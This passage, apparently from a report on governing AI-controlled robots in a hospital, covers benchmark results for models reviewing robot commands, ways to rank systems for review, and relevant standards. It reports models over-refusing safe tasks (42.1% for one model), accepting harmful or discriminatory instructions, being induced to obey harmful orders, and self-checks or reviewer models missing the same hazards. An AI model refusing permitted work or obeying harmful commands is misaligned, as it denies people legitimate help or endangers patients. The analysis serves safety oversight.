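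*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often reviewing models are wrong, because its benchmark needed one to grade answers. Two human experts and five models marked the same 400 answers. The experts agreed with each other 99% of the time. GPT-5, the best of the models, agreed with the experts' consensus about 93% of the time. It passed 4.5% of the bad answers about single images and 5.9% of those about sequences of images, while the weakest model passed up to 13.7%. All five models had a reference answer to compare with. A model reviewing plans in a hospital would not have one, so it would probably pass more bad plans.

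The reviewer can also examine a simulated outcome. A "world model" generates video of what the robot's camera would see if the robot carried out a command, so a reviewer could watch the soup spill before it happens. Researchers have used such predictions to look for unsafe behaviour before deployment. Using them to approve live commands is harder, because the prediction takes time and must be physically accurate. If the simulation wrongly shows the bowl staying upright, the reviewer will approve a command that spills the soup.

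The reviewer also has to recognise danger in video, which models have done less accurately than in text. ASIMOV-2.0 includes scenarios based on reports from US emergency departments. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely type of injury in an average of 92.3% of the written scenarios. Jindal and colleagues found accuracy gaps on generated videos of 40% for GPT-5 and 27% for Claude, and a smaller gap for Gemini.

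### Refusing a harmful order

Early tests focused on whether agents refuse dangerous instructions. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes SafeAgentBench (2024), which used a simulated home, as among the first to assess whether language-model agents plan physical tasks safely. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) notes that its instructions were explicitly dangerous, so an agent could simply refuse them. Its tasks were also short, averaging about four objects and three steps.

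In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2025), Hundt and colleagues tested language models with written questions about robots working around people. The models accepted some harmful instructions, including taking away people's mobility aids. They also treated people differently by identity, for example labelling "mute" people untrustworthy but not "able-bodied" people. Such bias would matter in a hospital even if a robot never touched anyone. The study tested only the models' text responses, so it doesn't show how often a working robot would behave this way.

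The best models now rarely accept a plainly harmful order. Cui and colleagues tested 16 models on 1,092 tasks with a single generated image and 540 with a sequence of frames from a generated video. For each task, the model had to choose a response, such as going ahead, refusing, asking a question, adding precautions or calling a person. The table gives results for the 540 sequence tasks, including the results of a model the researchers trained themselves.

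| Model | Accepted a harmful task | Went ahead when it should not have | Did not simply go ahead with a safe task | Fully correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 3.4% | 42.1% | 61.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.3% | 7.0% | 26.3% | 57.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2.5% | 10.2% | 31.6% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 13.9% | 23.2% | 47.4% | 13.1% |
| RoboBrain2.0-7B | 83.5% | 88.3% | 1.8% | 9.6% |
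| EmbodiSafety-4B (Qwen3.5-4B after training) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 71.9% | 27.4% |

Although RoboBrain is made for robots, it went ahead with almost everything. An organisation therefore can't assume that a small robotics model will behave as safely as the well-known large models.

Even the zero for Claude Opus 5.5 should be interpreted with care. For 20.3% of the harmful tasks, the model chose a response other than refusal, such as a question or a precaution. Adding a precaution to a harmful task may still help someone carry it out.

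Refusal rates are also weak evidence of how a model will respond to people who deliberately try to get around its refusals. Researchers have induced robots controlled by language models, including commercial robots, to carry out harmful instructions. A May 2026 survey by Li and colleagues lists unstable planning under such attempts among the field's overlooked problems.

### Noticing a hazard nobody mentioned

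Most dangerous tasks in a hospital will start with a reasonable request, such as "warm up this patient's lunch". *SafetyALFRED* (2026) tests agents on this problem using household tasks. At each step, the agent has to check for hazards and correct any it finds before continuing.

Farag and colleagues tested models' ability to notice danger separately from their ability to plan. In the first part, nine language models judged 1,000 single actions, half of them safe. Wiping a stove burner, for example, is safe only if the burner is cold. Gemini 3 Pro recognised 99.2% of the unsafe actions, but also called 22.7% of the safe ones unsafe. Qwen3-32B was more balanced, correctly judging 91.8% of the unsafe actions and 93.4% of the safe ones.

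These models received a written description of every object, including properties such as temperature and cleanliness. A robot would have to work out from a camera image that a burner is hot, so these results show what models can infer from perfect information.

False alarms also reduce safety. Claude Opus 5.5 did not go ahead in 42.1% of the safe tasks in the table. If a delivery robot asked a nurse for help that often, the nurse would probably start approving its requests out of habit.

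### From noticing to acting safely

In the second part of their test, Farag and colleagues asked the models to plan 243 household tasks, in scenes that averaged 96 objects and 12 potential hazards. To microwave a potato, for example, an agent might have to take a metal knife off the plate first, and close the fridge and switch off the microwave afterwards. A text-based simulator carried out the plan, checked each action for hazards and then inspected the kitchen.

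Gemini 3 Pro completed 78.19% of the tasks safely, and no other model reached 65%. If Gemini had avoided each of 12 hazards as reliably as it recognised unsafe actions (99.2%), about 91% of its plans would have been free of hazards (0.992¹² ≈ 0.91). Some of the gap between 91% and 78.19% may come from tasks it failed to complete. But *Vision-Language-Action Safety* reports that many agents in AGENTSAFE, another simulated benchmark, also detected hazards and then planned unsafely.

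Cui and colleagues examined sequences in which a task needed precautions and the model had both identified the hazard and chosen the right response. Claude Opus 5.5 still proposed an unsuitable action or inadequate precautions in 20.2% of these cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 27.1%. In the hospital, a robot that fails this way might correctly report that the soup is hot and that a child is near, and then propose only to carry the bowl more slowly.

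The scoring was also lenient, because an answer could pass by covering only half of the necessary precautions. Some of the score may come from the wording of the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol made a fully correct decision on 32.3% of the single-image tasks when it saw only the text, compared with 50.3% when it also saw the image.

Training made the small models safer partly by making them do less. After training on up to 40,000 examples, Qwen3.5-4B no longer accepted any of the harmful tasks in the sequences, but it handed 55.6% of recoverable failures to a person, up from 7.1%.

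Neither benchmark involved a robot. *SafeMind* (2025) groups the failures of such agents by the stage where they occur: understanding the task, perceiving the surroundings, planning, or generating movements. A model that answers questions about images or writes a plan never reaches the last stage. It could correctly decide to set the bowl down out of the child's reach, but a robot arm carrying out that decision could still tip the bowl.

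### Safety results for Gemini Robotics

Google DeepMind has published safety results with each generation of its robotics models. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) reported that its robotics reasoning model and the general model Gemini 2.0 Flash scored about the same on the first ASIMOV benchmark. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) reported that a model trained to reason about safety first achieved the best results so far on tasks that require pointing to objects while following safety rules.

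Labellerr's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* reports that ER 1.6, a reasoning model released in April 2026, improved on Gemini 3.0 Flash by 6% in written injury scenarios and 10% in video. These figures are second-hand, since Labellerr did not develop the model.

The next version, ER 2, followed in July 2026. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) says that ER 2 outperforms ER 1.6 and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting nearby people. It also says that ER 2 halted a humanoid robot when a person was near and resumed work once the area was clear. This comes closer to testing a real action than a question about an image does, but the announcement doesn't give the number of trials or the failure rate.

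Correct judgements can also come too late. Hansen and Xu tested whether ER 2 could find the important moment in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee. It was off by 0.96 seconds on average. A robot pouring 30 millilitres a second would pour almost 30 millilitres too much if it stopped that late. In ASIMOV-2.0, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to name the last moment when a robot could have prevented an injury, and it came within half a second of the human answer in only 56% of the videos.

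With ER 2, the company introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that tests the reasoning model as a supervisor of the VLA. According to Parada, it measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when uncertain. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, calls the benchmark necessary but insufficient. A good score does not certify the whole machine or establish what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

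Google DeepMind sets a stricter limit. In its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), it tells users not to use its robotics models for safety-critical work, such as in healthcare and transportation. If the hospital's patient-repositioning robot ran on ER 2, the hospital would be ignoring the developer's instructions.

### Do several layers add up to an independent check?

Developers don't claim that a model's judgement is enough. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but an accident happens only if the holes line up. The case for the semantic layer, which relies on the model's judgement, is strong because a scanner will never detect that a bottle contains bleach. Even an unreliable check for that danger is better than none, provided nobody removes another safeguard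 because of it.

A second safety layer can catch the model's mistakes only if it works independently of the model. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes the model as triggering low-level safety systems, such as collision avoidance, when needed. If a safety system acts only when the model triggers it, neither layer protects a person the model fails to detect. A system that runs continuously on its own sensor can still protect that person. Google DeepMind says that its models' ability to stop when a person enters the work area "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system", so a buyer needs to find out what else would stop the robot.

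A model that mistook bleach for water while planning will probably make the same mistake when it reviews the plan, since both steps use the same image and the same training. Self-review can still correct some errors. Jindal and colleagues found that models broke fewer rules when they had more time to reason, and that smaller models improved the most. But extra reasoning is unlikely to supply knowledge the model lacks. In Genentech's laboratory test, for example, Claude kept stirring up bubbles until people explained the cause.

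A separate reviewing model can count as an independent check, but it adds little protection if it fails for the same reasons as the first model ("What automatic checks can stand between the model and the machine?"). Even models from different companies probably learned from much of the same material, so they may miss some of the same problems.

### How much credit to give

Jindal and colleagues hope that better models will eventually meet standards such as ISO 13849-1, which defines the performance levels, but current models are a long way off. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model on the benchmark, wrongly goes ahead 3.4% of the time. If the delivery robot's model had that error rate and the robot encountered one hazardous situation a day, it would make about one error a month, or 1.4 × 10⁻³ an hour. That is 14 times the highest rate of dangerous failures allowed for performance level a, the lowest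 level. The benchmark's situations may be harder than those of an ordinary day, and many errors would injure nobody, but the other models did worse than Claude Opus 5.5.

A reviewer should therefore not count a self-check as an independent check. If it is the only safeguard against the wrong chemical, the hospital should write on the last line of its register that nothing stops a bad command. Once the hospital has tested the self-check on its own tasks, it can list the self-check on a separate line as a reason to expect fewer bad commands. It should also record the model version and the rules the model received on that line, because a change to either requires a new test.

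A separate reviewing model can go on the last line only after it passes the same test as a human reviewer, with hazards taken from that hospital.

Where a mistake could kill someone, the hospital can often change the task so that safety no longer depends on the model's judgement. The kitchen can send soup in sealed containers at a temperature that doesn't scald, and the laboratory can store bleach where the liquid handler can't reach it.

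## Which systems should be reviewed first?

Testing a check properly can take months, and a hospital may have dozens of register entries whose last line is empty or doubtful. The hospital can decide which systems to review first by category, risk graph, recoverability or score. Each method needs different information, and each can leave a dangerous system until last.

### Categories

The quickest method is to list the dangerous kinds of use and review whatever is on the list. The Office of Management and Budget's memo M-25-21 (2025) does this for US federal agencies. It names 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. One is the movement of robots, vehicles or industrial equipment that could cause significant injury. Others include the medically relevant functions of medical devices, the use of hazardous chemicals, and safety-critical functions of government facilities.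 Agencies must test a high-impact system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it and train its operators.

A reviewer can sort systems this way with only an accurate description of each. If the hypothetical hospital were federal, its robots and insulin pump would clearly be on the list. The ventilation optimiser would be on it only if someone realised that air pressure in an operating theatre is safety-critical.

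The presumption applies only if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for an agency's decision or action. An unmediated action easily meets this test. When the optimiser slows a fan, for example, its output is the only basis for the action. Advice is harder to classify. Human oversight alone does not rule out the high-impact label, but the hospital could argue that the ventilator adviser's output is one of several things a clinician considers. M-25-21 allows such an exception if an official notifies the agency's chief AI officer in writing, and the agency must publish a summary of its reasons.

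#### Disputed exceptions

US federal agencies labelled 445 AI uses high-impact in 2025, about 12% of the total, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Government Executive (2026) reports that 215 of them were at the Department of Veterans Affairs, including a voice bot for call centres and a tool that summarises clinical data. Neither tool takes physical actions, so reviewers can't use the label to justify reviewing a robot before a voice bot.

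Agencies presumed another 110 uses to be high-impact but then decided they were not, about one for every four they labelled high-impact. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, told FedScoop that many agencies had said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. She called the definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, said the wording could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She thought it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

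Brookings also matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that carried a risk label in 2024, 85% kept one, but 32 lost it. For more than half of those 32, agencies said the use did not form "the principal basis" for a decision. The wording in M-25-21 is "a principal basis", which allows several, so an agency that looks for the single main basis is applying a narrower test than the memo's.

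The 2024 policy had separate categories for AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety. According to *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026), only the rights category depended on a "principal basis", while the safety category covered systems whose actions could significantly affect human life, the environment or infrastructure. Merging the two matters particularly for physical systems because it applied the "principal basis" test to them as well.

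The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) presents the single category as a way to track uses that need extra diligence. It says that accountability will follow existing processes for government IT, without added layers of approval, and criticises the previous administration's "risk-averse approach". It does not explain the "principal basis" test. One argument for a narrow test is that reviewers have limited time. If the test covered every use in which AI played some part, the dangerous systems would have to wait behind hundreds of others.

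The label also creates work for the people who assign it. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the required practices in place or stop using the AI. When FedScoop asked 28 agencies about the deadline, some had complied, others had reclassified uses, and a few appeared to have missed it. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a reclassification corrected a mistake or avoided a review. An organisation that uses categories should therefore have someone other than the system's owner approve each exception.

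### Risk graphs

A risk graph replaces the list with a few questions about each hazard. In the ISO 13849-1 version, the questions are how bad the injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they could avoid it. The answers determine the performance level, from a to e, that the machine's safety function must reach.

| Injury and exposure | People can avoid it | People can hardly avoid it |
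|---|---|---|
| Slight injury, rare or brief exposure | a | b |
| Slight injury, frequent or long exposure | b | c |
| Serious injury, rare or brief exposure | c | d |
| Serious injury, frequent or long exposure | d | e |

An injury is slight if it normally heals and serious if it is permanent or fatal. Exposure generally counts as frequent if it happens more than once every 15 minutes. The hospital's patient-repositioning robot needs level e because it could seriously injure a patient, who is in its arms throughout the movement and cannot roll away. The delivery robot could break a visitor's hip, and it meets people all day, but it needs only level d because most of them can step aside.

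ISO 26262, the standard for electronic safety in road vehicles, combines similar judgements. Engineers rate severity from 1 to 3, exposure from 1 to 4, and how hard the situation is to control from 1 to 3. The standard's table assigns grades as if the three ratings were added. A total of 7 gives the lowest safety grade, A, and a total of 10 gives the highest, D. A fault that could kill someone (3) in everyday driving (4) totals 8 and gets a B if nearly every driver could easily correct it (1). In a driverless car, there may be nobody who can correct it (3), so the total is 10 and the grade is D.

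Neither graph requires a failure rate for the AI model, which is useful because a hospital rarely has one. However, anyone using either graph must understand the machine well enough to imagine its worst hazards. ISO 13849-1 lets designers lower the level by one if they can justify a low probability of the dangerous event, but for a learned model they would need evidence from where it will be used.

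The graph is a coarse way to order reviews. It has only five results and does not distinguish one death from twenty. It also rates the hazard as if the safety function did not exist yet, because it is used to decide how good that function must be, so a robot gets the same grade with or without a working scanner.

### Recoverability

In November 2026 Liu and Liu proposed "recoverability-gated entrustment", in which a clinical robot's authority depends on how well people could recover from a plausible failure as well as on how well the robot performs. Recoverability has four parts, and the table applies them to two of the hospital's systems.

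| Part of recoverability | Insulin pump gives too much | Ventilation optimiser lowers theatre pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability | A glucose sensor can sound an alarm | Perhaps nobody notices until wounds become infected days later |
| Interruptibility | Staff can stop the pump, but not the insulin already delivered | Staff can restore the pressure within minutes, once they know |
| Reversibility or clinical compensability | Glucose counteracts the insulin | Antibiotics cure some of the infections |
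| Consequence boundedness | One patient | Everyone who has surgery before someone notices |

The optimiser does worse than the insulin system, even though a setpoint is easy to change back and nobody can take insulin out of a patient. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* (Liu and Liu, 2026), which is about software agents, explains this difference. Reversibility means whether an action can be undone, while recoverability means whether the patient's care can still return to an acceptable course. An irreversible action may leave good options for treatment, and a reversible action that nobody detects may use up the time for treatment.

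Five criteria, which Liu and Liu call PACER-AI, determine whether to authorise a physical action:

- **P**erception reliability, or how dependably the system senses the patient and the surroundings.
- **A**ction scope and actuation envelope, which cover what the machine may do and within what physical limits.
- **C**linical context and control locus, meaning where the machine works and who controls it.
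- **E**vidence through action-grounded validation, which means testing the physical action and not only the model's output.
- **R**ecoverability, responsibility and forensic sufficiency. The last of these requires records good enough to reconstruct an accident.

The proposal also includes a "physical entrustment ladder", which applies to machines an idea similar to one in medical training, where supervisors give trainees more independent work as they prove competent. Liu and Liu illustrate the method with a robot that repositions patients. If it fails the recovery criteria, the clinic has to restrict it, redesign it or refuse authorisation. If the hospital's own robot moves too fast for the nurse to stop it, the hospital could slow it down, limit the force of its arms, or have nurses turn the patient.

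Nobody has yet tested whether the method prevents injuries. It also needs much more information than a category or a risk graph, because someone has to work out how each failure would unfold and how staff would respond. It was designed to decide what a machine may do, not which machine to review first. If reviewers used it alone to set the order of review, it could rank a laboratory agent that destroys an irreplaceable tissue sample above a pump that can kill someone, because staff can treat the low glucose the pump causes but can't replace the sample.

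### Scores

Many organisations rate severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. A "risk matrix" shows the same ratings on a coloured grid. The method is quick and gives every system a number, and people may discover unrecorded hazards when they meet to agree on the ratings.

Multiplying likelihood by severity can rank hazards in the wrong order. Suppose each step on either scale represents a tenfold increase, so that a death (severity 5) is 100 times as bad as a moderate injury (severity 3). One machine kills someone every 20 years, which rates a 1 for likelihood, and another causes two moderate injuries a year, which rates a 3. The first machine scores 1 × 5 = 5 and the second scores 3 × 3 = 9. But a death every 20 years is as bad, on average, as five moderate injuries a year, so the first machine should rank higher.

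The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that such errors are a general problem. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can give very different risks the same rating, and two people can rate the same risk in opposite ways. When frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare, a matrix can do worse than choosing at random. Many hospital hazards fit this pattern, since robots bump into people far more often than they kill them.

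Adding the ratings would help if every step were tenfold, because adding the exponents of two powers of ten is the same as multiplying the numbers. But the likelihood ratings would still be guesses, since an organisation that has used a model for three months has little basis for choosing between "once in ten years" and "once in a hundred years".

### Who has been hurt by robots at work?

Injury records seem like the obvious replacement for those guesses. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 deaths in 26 years of federal records. Stationary robots accounted for 83% of them. Typically, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, often during maintenance.

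*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) examined severe injuries that employers reported to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration from 2015 to 2022 and found 77 accidents involving robots. Of these, 54 involved stationary robots and caused 66 injuries, mostly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots and caused 27 injuries, mainly fractures of the leg and foot.

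Maintenance is dangerous because it brings people inside the area that safeguards normally keep clear. In November 2023 an industrial robot at a South Korean produce-distribution centre crushed a man who was inspecting its sensor. Yonhap news agency reported that the robot appeared to have misidentified him as a box of vegetables. Reviewers should therefore ask who is near a machine during maintenance as well as in normal use.

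The counts do not show which type of robot is more dangerous, because they do not include how many robots of each type were working near people. Suppose, for illustration, that 300,000 stationary robots and 40,000 mobile ones were. The 54 accidents would then be 1.8 for every 10,000 stationary robots, and the 23 would be about 5.8 for every 10,000 mobile ones, so the mobile robots would have about three times the accident rate despite having fewer than half as many accidents. Even that comparison would be unfair if one type spent more hours around people.

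These records also cover only employees, so they would omit a patient injured by the repositioning robot. Most of the robots in the records probably ran fixed programs. A low injury count for hospital robots controlled by AI models may just mean that few were in use and that the records left out patients.

### The hospital's systems under each method

The table applies all four methods to the hospital as if it were a federal hospital, using invented ratings. The risk graph covers each machine's worst hazard, and the delivery robot's row covers only its wheels.

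| System (illustration) | Category | Risk graph | Recoverability (1 = worst) | Severity × likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor delivery robot | High-impact | d | 5 | 3 × 5 = 15 |
| Patient-repositioning robot | High-impact | e | 3 | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| Closed-loop insulin pump | High-impact | e | 4 | 5 × 2 = 10 |
| Ventilation optimiser | High-impact if someone recognises theatre pressure as safety-critical | e | 1 | 5 × 1 = 5 |
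| Laboratory agent | High-impact if it can injure staff or handles hazardous chemicals | c | 2 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| Ventilator adviser | Presumed high-impact, but open to dispute | Not applicable; it commands no machine | 6 | 5 × 2 = 10 |

The categories don't rank the systems, and the risk graph leaves three of them tied at level e. The laboratory agent is rated only c because its graph covers the arm, which technicians seldom approach and can usually avoid. But the agent ranks second for recoverability because the liquid handler could ruin a patient's only tissue sample.

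The two rankings differ most on the ventilation optimiser, which comes first when systems are ranked by recoverability and last when they are ranked by score. Staff gave it a 1 for likelihood because no one has traced an infection to it. But no one has looked, and an infection that appears a week after surgery has many possible causes. The delivery robot has the highest score because people notice and report every bump. A score based on incident reports therefore gives priority to hazards that staff can already see.

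### A workable order

An organisation can combine the useful parts of these methods by asking five questions in a fixed order. Each question only breaks ties left by the ones before it:

1. What is the worst credible injury: death, lasting injury, or an injury that heals?
2. Has a test shown that an independent check would stop the command that causes it?
3. How well could people recover from that injury or prevent it from getting worse?
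4. How many people are exposed, including maintenance staff and visitors?
5. Has the system, or the way people use it, changed recently?

An injury is "credible" if one plausible wrong command could cause it in ordinary use or maintenance, without a string of unrelated accidents. Severity comes first because people can usually estimate it before a review, whereas they often learn the likelihood only from the review itself. Kallur reports in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that the association's non-binding guidance on AI agents in clinics similarly recommends matching the rigour of a review to the potential consequences of failure.

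The car industry offers a precedent for no longer multiplying risk ratings. Its engineers used to multiply ratings for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection to get a "risk priority number". In 2019 the American and German industry associations replaced that number in their joint handbook with a table that puts the most emphasis on severity, then frequency, then detection.

Asking the questions in order also prevents a good answer to one from offsetting a bad answer to another. Liu and Liu similarly say that when one of their measures of how much opportunity remains to correct a patient's care is dangerously low, the others should not offset it. For example, a fast response team does not help a patient whose problem nobody can detect.

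In the hospital, the first three questions are enough to settle the order of the five systems that command machines.

| Order | System (illustration) | Worst credible injury | Tested check against it | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ventilation optimiser | Death from an infected wound | None | Poor; the infection appears days later |
| 2 | Patient-repositioning robot | Death after a fall from the bed | None; nobody has tested the nurse | Poor, although the nurse sees the fall |
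| 3 | Closed-loop insulin pump | Death from low glucose | None; the dose limit allows repeated overdoses | Fair; an alarm sounds and glucose helps |
| 4 | Laboratory agent | Lasting injury, if a ruined sample delays a diagnosis | None on the liquid handler | Poor; staff cannot replace the sample |
| 5 | Corridor delivery robot (wheels) | Lasting injury from a broken hip | Scanner, if it passed its test | Fair |

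The robot's drawer lock needs its own place in the queue. It would come fourth, after the pump and before the laboratory agent. Nothing stops the robot from opening the wrong drawer, and the wrong medicine can kill, but a nurse may notice the mistake before giving the medicine. The ventilator adviser belongs in the hospital's review of medical software, which should not wait until the reviews in this queue are finished.

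The last two questions matter when an organisation has several similar machines. If two wards have the same model of repositioning robot, the robot that turns 30 patients a day should be reviewed before the one that turns three. If both are equally busy, the one that had a software update last week should be reviewed first. A larger change can also affect the answers to the earlier questions. M-25-21 calls a change a "significant modification" if it alters the AI's impact so much that earlier evaluations become misleading. After such a change, the organisation should ask all five questions again.

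This order can waste time, because it puts a machine that could kill someone but has an excellent check ahead of an unchecked machine that could break someone's hip. The delay is usually short. Confirming that a scanner stops a robot may take an afternoon, and once the check has passed, the deadlier machine can leave the front of the queue. Trusting the check without testing it is risky, since the Cruise taxi and Uber's test car both had safeguards that looked adequate on paper but proved inadequate.

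### Frequent bruises and unknown dangers

Reviewing systems strictly in order of severity can leave a mild hazard unreviewed indefinitely. Suppose the delivery robot's scanner misses feet, and the robot bruises two people a day, causing 730 bruises a year. If the hospital finds a new and potentially deadly system every week, it will never review the robot.

The hospital should check whether the hazard is really mild. If one bump in a thousand knocks someone over, the robot will cause a fall about every 16 months. A fall can break an older patient's hip, so the worst credible injury would be more serious than a bruise. For hazards that really are mild, the hospital could reserve every fifth review for the system with the most recorded injuries. It also shouldn't need a full review to slow the robot down or lower its scanner. The five questions are for allocating reviewers' time, and a visible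 fault with a cheap repair can go straight to maintenance.

Unknown severity causes the opposite problem. Suppose the laboratory agent has write access to a controller labelled "AUX-3", and nobody knows what the controller operates. If the hospital rates the unknown danger as low, a department can move its systems down the queue by not finding out what they do. But rating every unknown as deadly would soon fill the front of the queue with systems whose effects are unknown.

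The hospital can instead put the controller at the front of the queue and give a technician a day or two at most to trace its cable. If the cable leads to a drinks fridge, the controller moves to the back of the queue. If it leads to an oxygen valve, the controller stays at the front. If the technician can't tell where it leads, the hospital should assume the controller could kill someone and remove the agent's access. Liu and Liu take the same approach to missing medical data. In their example, an overdue blood test for a patient on the blood thinner warfarin counts as uncertainty, not as evidence that the patient is safe.

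Reviewers can often judge how severe the harm from a system could be by its physical limits, even when they don't understand its AI model. They can look up how hard a motor pushes, how hot a heater gets or how much a pump holds. Many insulin pumps hold 200 to 300 units, and delivering all of them at once could kill a patient, regardless of how the forecasting model works. A liquid handler that moves a few millilitres at a time can make much less toxic gas than someone emptying two bottles into a sink.

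### What to suspend in the meantime

A system that could kill or permanently injure someone, and has no tested check against that injury, should not keep its full authority while it waits for review. The organisation should usually suspend only the AI's permission to act, rather than the whole machine. Similarly, M-25-21 requires an agency whose high-impact use does not comply to "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". Liu and Liu distinguish four levels of permission for software agents: full execution, restricted execution, recommendations only, and human control. They propose automatically reducing an agent's authority when conditions no longer justify it, while monitoring continues.

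The table shows how the hospital could reduce each system's authority.

| System (illustration) | Suspend | Use instead | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilation optimiser | Writing setpoints to the controller | The old fixed program, with the optimiser's advice on a screen | Higher energy bills |
| Patient-repositioning robot | Movements too fast for the nurse to stop | Slow movements with a nurse watching, or turning by hand | Slower care; back injuries among nurses |
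| Closed-loop insulin pump | Doses based on the learned forecast | A preset rate, with extra glucose tests | More work; possibly worse glucose control |
| Laboratory agent | Work on patient samples, including disposal | Practice runs with test liquids | Slower results |
| Corridor delivery robot | Opening the medicine drawer by itself | A nurse's key | A few seconds per delivery |

The substitute has to be safer than the system it replaces. If nurses are short of time and miss glucose tests, a preset insulin rate could be more dangerous than the pump's learned forecast. M-25-21 lets an agency's chief AI officer waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risk. It also allows a waiver if compliance would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", which is a weaker reason when the system can kill someone.

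The memo exempts pilots from its minimum practices if they are small, short and certified by the chief AI officer. That exemption is too generous for machines, because a robot in a small pilot can still injure someone badly. The hospital should apply the same suspensions to pilots.

Each suspension needs a review date and a named person who can lift it. Otherwise staff may bypass it, or the hospital may lose a useful machine because nobody tested it. Deadlines can at least force a decision. When the Department of Homeland Security updated its inventory in July 2026, more than three months after the federal deadline, it had filled in most of the missing risk information. FedScoop found that the department had also withdrawn claims that some systems were in use, and retired others.

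## Which risk-management frameworks and standards apply?

A reviewer who starts on the ventilation optimiser, first in the hypothetical hospital's queue, needs criteria to judge it against. Governments and standards bodies have published many frameworks and standards that could supply them. Most are voluntary, although a law or contract can make them compulsory ("What does the law require?"). Some cover who in an organisation should make decisions about AI and what to record, while others cover how engineers can make a machine less dangerous or limit how often its protective stop may fail. A hospital that followed only the first kind could keep complete records of a robot without having any way to stop it.

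### Who decides, and what they record

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) lists the framework's four functions as govern, map, measure and manage. The hospital would "govern" the optimiser by naming someone responsible for it. That person would "map" the risk by finding out which rooms the optimiser controls and whom a wrong air pressure could harm. Staff would "measure" the risk by testing the system, and managers would "manage" it by deciding whether to restrict the system, repair it or accept the risk.

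The two items in NIST's framework that matter most for machines call for evidence that a system can fail safely, particularly in unfamiliar conditions, and for a way to override or switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. The framework gives no distances, forces or failure rates, so the hospital would have to find those elsewhere.

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and outside auditors can certify that the organisation meets them. ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) adapts ISO's general risk-management method to AI, but it is guidance, so organisations can't be certified against it.

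ISO/IEC 42001 certification covers the hospital's procedures, not its machines. In principle, the hospital could assess the optimiser, record that nothing checks its setpoints, have a manager accept the risk, and pass the audit, while air in the operating theatre could still flow the wrong way. But poor management does cause accidents. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB criticised Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of operators, which are what these frameworks try to improve.

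### Making the machine less dangerous

ISO 12100, the basic standard for machine safety, sets the order in which designers should reduce risk. They first remove or reduce the hazard itself, then add safeguards against what remains, and only then rely on warnings and training. For the patient-repositioning robot, they would begin with weaker motors and padded arms, then add a force limit, and finally write instructions for the nurse. An organisation that responds to every hazard with "staff must supervise the robot" has skipped the first two steps.

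ISO's technical report TR 22100-5 (2021) explains how to include machine learning in the risk assessment when designers have confined it to specific limits. The report excludes models that can act beyond their limits with unpredictable effects, as well as AI inside safety systems. A repositioning robot whose learned movements stay within a fixed range of speed and force would be covered. The laboratory agent, which writes its own steps and may discover new equipment, probably would not.

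#### Where the robot works

More detailed standards cover particular kinds of robot, and their scope depends on where the robot works and who is nearby. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots. Its first part, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), treats the robot as an incomplete machine because the danger also depends on its gripper, task and surroundings. The second part covers the complete installation. The 2025 edition does not apply where the public has access, so it could suit an arm in a locked laboratory but not a robot in a hospital corridor.

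ISO 13482 applies to robots used among the public. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots. The draft second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, extends to professional and commercial uses and sets requirements for physical contact with people. ISO does not intend it for industrial or medical applications. The draft would normally cover the delivery robot, because it carries things, but not the repositioning robot, because it is a medical robot.

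ISO 14971 sets out risk management for medical devices, and the IEC 60601 series covers the safety of electrical ones. In that series, IEC 60601-1-10 deals with controllers that measure something in a patient's body and adjust a treatment in response, as the insulin pump does.

#### Robots that fall over without power

Cutting the power makes most robots safer, but a two-legged robot may fall on someone. BSI, the British standards body, explains that the existing standards did not fully cover such machines, because one for driverless trucks excluded them, ISO 10218 did not address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 did not address industrial sites.

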